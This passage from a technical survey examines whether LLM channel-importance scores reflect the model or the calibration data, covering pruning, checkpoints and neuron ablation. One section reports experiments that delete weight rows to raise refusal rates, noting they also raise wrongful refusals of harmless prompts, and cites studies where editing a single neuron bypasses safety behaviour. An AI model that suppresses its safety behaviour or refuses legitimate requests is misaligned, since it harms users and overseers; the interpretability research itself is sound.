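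*GPrune-LLM* uses the second text to find which channels change rank. It groups channels with similar weights and similar shifts in rank, so that it doesn't rank steady channels against ones that depend heavily on the text. For groups with weak and changeable scores, it takes the ranking from whichever text gives more consistent results across repeated samples. It then sets how much of each group to remove by training the cut-offs to keep the pruned model's predictions close to the original's on both texts.

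*GPrune-LLM* helps most under heavy pruning. Adding it to the token-weighted scores improved accuracy by 1.5 points at half size, but by only 0.1 points when the model kept 70% or 80%. Adding it to plain FLAP at half size raised accuracy from 41.5% to 46.4%. Learning the cut-offs, with channels in arbitrary groups of equal size, accounted for 3.4 of those 4.9 points. Grouping channels by their behaviour across texts added 0.3, and choosing the more consistent text for each unreliable group added 1.2. Most of the improvement therefore came from extra training on how much to remove, which takes about 40 minutes per pass on one GPU, and much less came from identifying the channels that depend on the text.

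## Are important channels a property of the model or of the data?

A scoring method returns a set of top-ranked channels for any text. Researchers can call that set "the important channels of Llama-3.1-8B" only if other text yields a similar set. The set could be a property of the model, of the particular sample, or of the model combined with a kind of text and a scoring method.

### What each reading predicts

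| Reading | New sample from the same domain | Sample from another domain |
|---|---|---|
| The set belongs to the model | Same channels | Same channels |
| The set belongs to the sample | Different channels | Different channels |
| The set belongs to the model, domain and score together | Same channels | Different channels |

All three allow for some change among channels close to the cut-off.

Let the loss proxy LP_i(D) be the average of ½(u_i s_i)² over all text of kind D. The weights and D determine its value, which a calibration run estimates from a sample. If importance is a property of the model, the same channels have the highest LP_i(D) for every D. If it is a property of the sample, the estimates are so noisy that the ranking mostly reflects which tokens the sample contained. If it is a property of the domain, a large enough sample gives a reliable ranking, but the ranking for code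 differs from the one for prose.

*HiFA4* takes an average Jaccard similarity well above 0.5 across varied prompts as a sign that the identity of outlier channels is "an intrinsic model property rather than an input artifact". Its five models meet that standard, but up to about a fifth of the channels still changed between prompts, so the claim holds better for the strongest outliers than for the whole set.

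Cherilyn and Safaai call the identities of supernodes "domain-conditioned", which makes them a property of the data. Their conclusion describes a small loss-critical core within the feed-forward layers, which sounds more like a property of the model. The two statements are compatible only if "core" refers to the concentration of LP and not to particular channels.

*RACE* uses the domain reading in its definitions. It defines a domain as a rule that determines which inputs belong to it, and treats a benchmark as a finite sample of those inputs.

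None of these papers argues that the channels identified as important depend on the particular sample of calibration text, but a researcher has to rule this out. Cherilyn and Safaai's overlap of 0.06 between domains doesn't rule it out without a comparison between samples from the same domain.

### Dependence on the text can be a fact about the model

The set of important channels can change with the domain without being arbitrary, because LP_i(code) depends on the model's weights just as much as LP_i(prose) does. Similarly, the traffic pattern at 8 a.m. is a fact about a city even though its busiest roads change during the day.

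When the calibration text is a mixture, the ranking of channels still depends on the proportions. LP is an average over tokens, so a channel's LP on a mixture is the weighted average of its LP on each part. Suppose channel P has an LP of 1.0 on prose and 0.1 on code, while channel C has 0.2 on prose and 2.0 on code. If 80% of the tokens are prose, P scores 0.82 and C scores 0.56. If half are prose, P scores 0.55 and C scores 1.1. P ranks higher only when prose makes up more than about 70% of the mixture. Calling a channel "important overall" assumes some proportion of each kind of text. The mix used in training is a natural choice, but someone who uses the model only for programming has good reason to choose another.

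Silencing the channels selected by the score in *RACE* does great damage on new problems from the same domain and little elsewhere, which is evidence against the view that the score merely reflects the particular calibration sample. In Qwen3-4B, silencing the feed-forward channels selected on MBPP+ and filtered with WikiText-2 cut accuracy on HumanEval+, a separate collection of Python problems, from 84% to 1%. Accuracy on general knowledge questions stayed at about 82%. In the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, silencing channels selected on MATH-500 cut accuracy on AMC from 80% to 14%, while general knowledge accuracy fell only from 85% to 83%.

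Within one selected set, importance may be a property of the model for some channels and of the data for others. *RACE* used gradient times activation on the same MBPP+ problems to choose five feed-forward channels per layer, without the WikiText-2 filter. Silencing them cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 94% to 2% and on general knowledge from 81% to 15%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The channels chosen using code therefore evidently included some that matter across tasks.

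A small fixed group of this kind can exist even when the average overlap is low. For the top 0.1% of channels by LP, Cherilyn and Safaai found an average similarity of 4.6% between domains, which corresponds to just over one shared channel out of about 14 in each layer. If the shared channel is the same every time, the model has a tiny fixed set of important channels, and the rest of the top set changes with the text. Researchers could check this by counting the domains in which each channel reaches the top set.

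### A fixed set may reflect only the scale of the weights

Finding the same channels on every text doesn't prove that they matter to what the model computes. The extreme values in channel 51 of Qwen3-8B's first layer are a property of the weights. They come from one large learned weight, so they recur on almost any input. *HiFA4* shrinks them by dividing each key channel by a factor and multiplying the matching query channel by the same factor. Attention scores depend only on the products of the two, so the model still computes exactly the same function. A factor of 3.72 would reduce the largest value from about 221 to 59.

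The same is true of feed-forward channels. If we multiply row i of W_up by 10 and divide the output column v_i by 10, the activation u_i becomes ten times larger, but the product u_i v_i and every output of the model stay the same. Activation power for that channel rises a hundredfold, which could lift it from the middle of the ranking into the top 1%. LP doesn't change, because the gradient s_i = v_i · g_y falls by a factor of ten. Scores that multiply activation by the size of the output weights, such as the one in *HADVQ*, don't change either.

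A plain activation score therefore depends partly on how the model divides a channel's size between its input and output weights. That division is the same for every calibration text, so it makes the selected set more stable but not more accurate. Training produced the division, so it isn't random, which may be why activation power still pruned Llama-3.1-8B nearly as well as LP did.

### How the set forms during training

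If the set of important channels depends on the model, it should change when the weights change and the text stays the same. Cherilyn and Safaai tested this on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published many checkpoints (versions saved during training). They computed LP on ten checkpoints, from about 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, using the same WikiText-2 calibration procedure for each.

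| Measure | Earliest checkpoint | Last checkpoint before the final model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a layer's LP in its top 1% | 18.6% | not stated | 71.7% |
| Jaccard similarity with the final model's top 1% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 100% by definition |

The share in the top 1% rose overall, with some reversals in the middle of training. The similarity between the supernodes and the final set rose from each checkpoint to the next. The earliest value is exactly the chance level for sets of this size, so the supernodes at the earliest checkpoint did not help predict those in the final model. At the last checkpoint before the final one, about a third of the supernodes were the same as in the final model.

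The model therefore acquires this concentration during training. The choice of channels also depends on the weights, because the selected channels changed while the kind of text stayed the same. But the results don't show how much of that change was noise, since two samples of WikiText-2 might also give different channels for the same checkpoint.

Cherilyn and Safaai conclude that the identities of the supernodes settle late in training, but their figures would look much the same if the identities never settled. If a few supernodes were replaced in every stretch of training, each checkpoint would still share more supernodes with the final model than the previous checkpoint did. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints would distinguish the two cases, because the overlap between neighbours would rise only if the set were settling. The nine earlier checkpoints also all came from the first stage of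 training, while the final model had been through a second, so part of the last change may be due to the second stage.

### Two different sets that both cause refusal

More than one set of channels may pass the same removal test. Eswar and colleagues looked for weight rows whose deletion would make a model refuse harmful requests. They tested chat versions of four models on five categories of request: hate, crime, adult content, medical and legal.

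1. They took 64 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a similar harmless one.
2. They used either LRP or integrated gradients to score how strongly each row pushed the model towards complying, and subtracted the ranking for harmless prompts from the ranking for harmful ones.
3. They lowered the scores of rows that also mattered for predicting ordinary text.
4. They deleted the highest-scoring rows and measured refusal on 500 harmful prompts from a separate test set.

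The table gives the results for hate. The similarity is between the top 1% of rows by each method.

| Model | Similarity between LRP and integrated gradients | Refusal before deletion | After deleting LRP's rows | After deleting integrated gradients' rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.051 | 44% | 75% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.058 | 42% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.059 | 49% | 82% | 84% |
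| Qwen3-8B | 0.049 | 65% | 96% | 91% |

Across all models and categories, the Jaccard similarity was between 0.03 and 0.06, which means the two methods shared 6 to 11% of their top rows. The similarity between LRP's rows and random ones was about 0.005. Both selections still made the models refuse far more often. Each refusal rate is the best from a search over at least 36 combinations of settings, so the exact percentages are somewhat inflated.

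To check that the particular rows mattered, Eswar and colleagues deleted the same number of random rows from each layer, three times per category. They ran this control only for LRP on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Category | LRP's rows | Random rows from the same layers, average |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The results for hate, crime and adult content are the most convincing. The medical and legal edits deleted 10% of all rows, which also destroyed the model's ability to solve school mathematics problems. But even the successful edits made the model wrongly refuse more harmless prompts that look harmful, raising the refusal rate on them from about 30% to between 57% and 88%.

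Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows are enough to produce it. They claim that the selected rows are sufficient (deleting them has the effect) and specific (deleting random rows from the same layers doesn't), but not that they are necessary or unique.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% is about 13,800 rows, and the two methods share only roughly 1,500 of them for hate. Both selections might still succeed mainly because of these shared rows. Random deletion can't rule this out, because it would rarely hit many of them. Deleting only the shared rows, and then only the unshared ones, would show whether this is the case.

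The experiment also shows why a description of a set of important channels should name the score used to select it. In Qwen3-8B, LRP's top rows for hate and for crime had a similarity of 0.445, while LRP's and integrated gradients' top rows for hate had a similarity of 0.049. Changing the method therefore replaced far more rows than changing the subject of the prompts, although both methods are gradient-based. The rows selected by mean activation had the opposite effect, and deleting them in Llama-3.1-8B lowered refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

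### Naming "the" neurons for a skill

*RACE* lists earlier studies that linked neurons to skills, languages and facts by averaging a score and keeping the neurons above a threshold. One calibration run shows only that these neurons scored highest on that sample with that score, although names such as "skill neurons" and "safety neurons" suggest a fixed part of the model. A successful removal test also shows that the neurons affect the behaviour, but not that they are the only ones that could have been selected.

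This may explain why studies locate safety behaviour in different parts of a model. Eswar and colleagues cite one study in which intervening on about 5% of neurons restores most safety behaviour, and another in which intervening on a single neuron is enough to bypass it. Other studies trace refusal to one direction in the residual stream or to several independent directions. These findings concern different interventions and could all be correct if the model has several ways to produce or suppress a refusal. A developer who monitors or protects only one published set of "safety neurons" might therefore leave the model open to other ways of suppressing refusals.

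Redundancy can also make important neurons look unimportant. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that help the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The paper first silenced nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers, so that they couldn't compensate. It then measured how far each removal shifted the predicted probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes.

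| Members of the group removed | Average KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

A researcher who silenced these neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, even though the group as a whole is necessary. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A score that rates each channel separately, as LP does, isn't designed to distinguish these two cases.

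### What a claim about the model needs

To support the claim that a set of important channels belongs to a model, a study needs five kinds of evidence:

1. **Separate samples from one domain.** Without this comparison, the study can't tell a domain effect from noise.
2. **Several domains.** They should differ as much as prose and code do, because two collections of general English text could agree on channels that a programming task wouldn't use.
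3. **The chance level.** The random sets used for comparison should have the same number of channels in each layer as the real ones.
4. **Several set sizes.** In Cherilyn and Safaai's data, the average similarity between domains for LP is still only 12.3% when the top set holds 5% of the channels, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the 1% cut-off.
5. **A removal test on text not used for scoring.** The study should remove the channels, measure the damage in each domain, and compare it with the damage from removing random channels in the same layers.

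The removal test matters because a ranking produces a list of top channels even when none of them are important to the task. In OLMo-3.1-32B, *RACE* used the same procedure to select "mathematics" channels in the attention and feed-forward layers. Silencing the top 1% of attention channels barely changed accuracy on MATH-500, from 86.4% to 85.6%. Silencing the top 1% of feed-forward channels cut it to 56.8%, a difference that the attention list alone would not have shown.

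It takes less evidence to show that a model relies on a set of channels than to show that the set is *the* mechanism, which requires ruling out other sets that could do the same job. The study of the "an" neurons searched for groups using ten million prompts and tested them on another ten million. It also tested the six neurons in the "an" group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", chosen regardless of whether the group had passed the earlier tests on them. Removing the six neurons changed most of the predictions, while removing six random neurons changed almost none. This is good evidence that the model relies on the group after the word "an". It doesn't show that another search would return the same list of groups, and the paper reports that its results are sensitive to the text used in the search.
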